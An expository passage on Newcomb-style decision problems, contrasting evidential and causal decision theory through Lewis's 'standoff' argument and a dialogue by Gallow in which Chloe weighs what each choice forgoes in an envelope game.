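Lewis had hoped everyone could agree that a predictor might reward irrational people, whichever theory of rationality is correct. He concluded that evidentialists could consistently deny this. Suppose a predictor credibly announces that he has left a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. If the irrational choice is supposed to be one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. At the time of choice, a follower of EDT can therefore never expect the irrational choice to be the one that goes with riches, while a follower of CDT can. Lewis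 called the result a standoff.

Causalists can still connect rationality with wealth if they count only the wealth that a choice adds. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe compares what she has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently. By this measure, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 and taking one always loses $1,000. She points out that if the predictor had paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before, nobody would say that Erica had earned it by refusing $1,000.

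In another of their games, this standard favours the choice that earns less on average. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, forecast that the player would take Y. Otherwise it is empty. A player who takes X gets $10 on average, $10 less than she would have got from Y. A player who takes Y gets $20, but X would have given her $90 on average, so she forgoes $70. Chloe therefore has to take X, because she forgoes less that way, although she expects half as much money as Erica, who takes Y.
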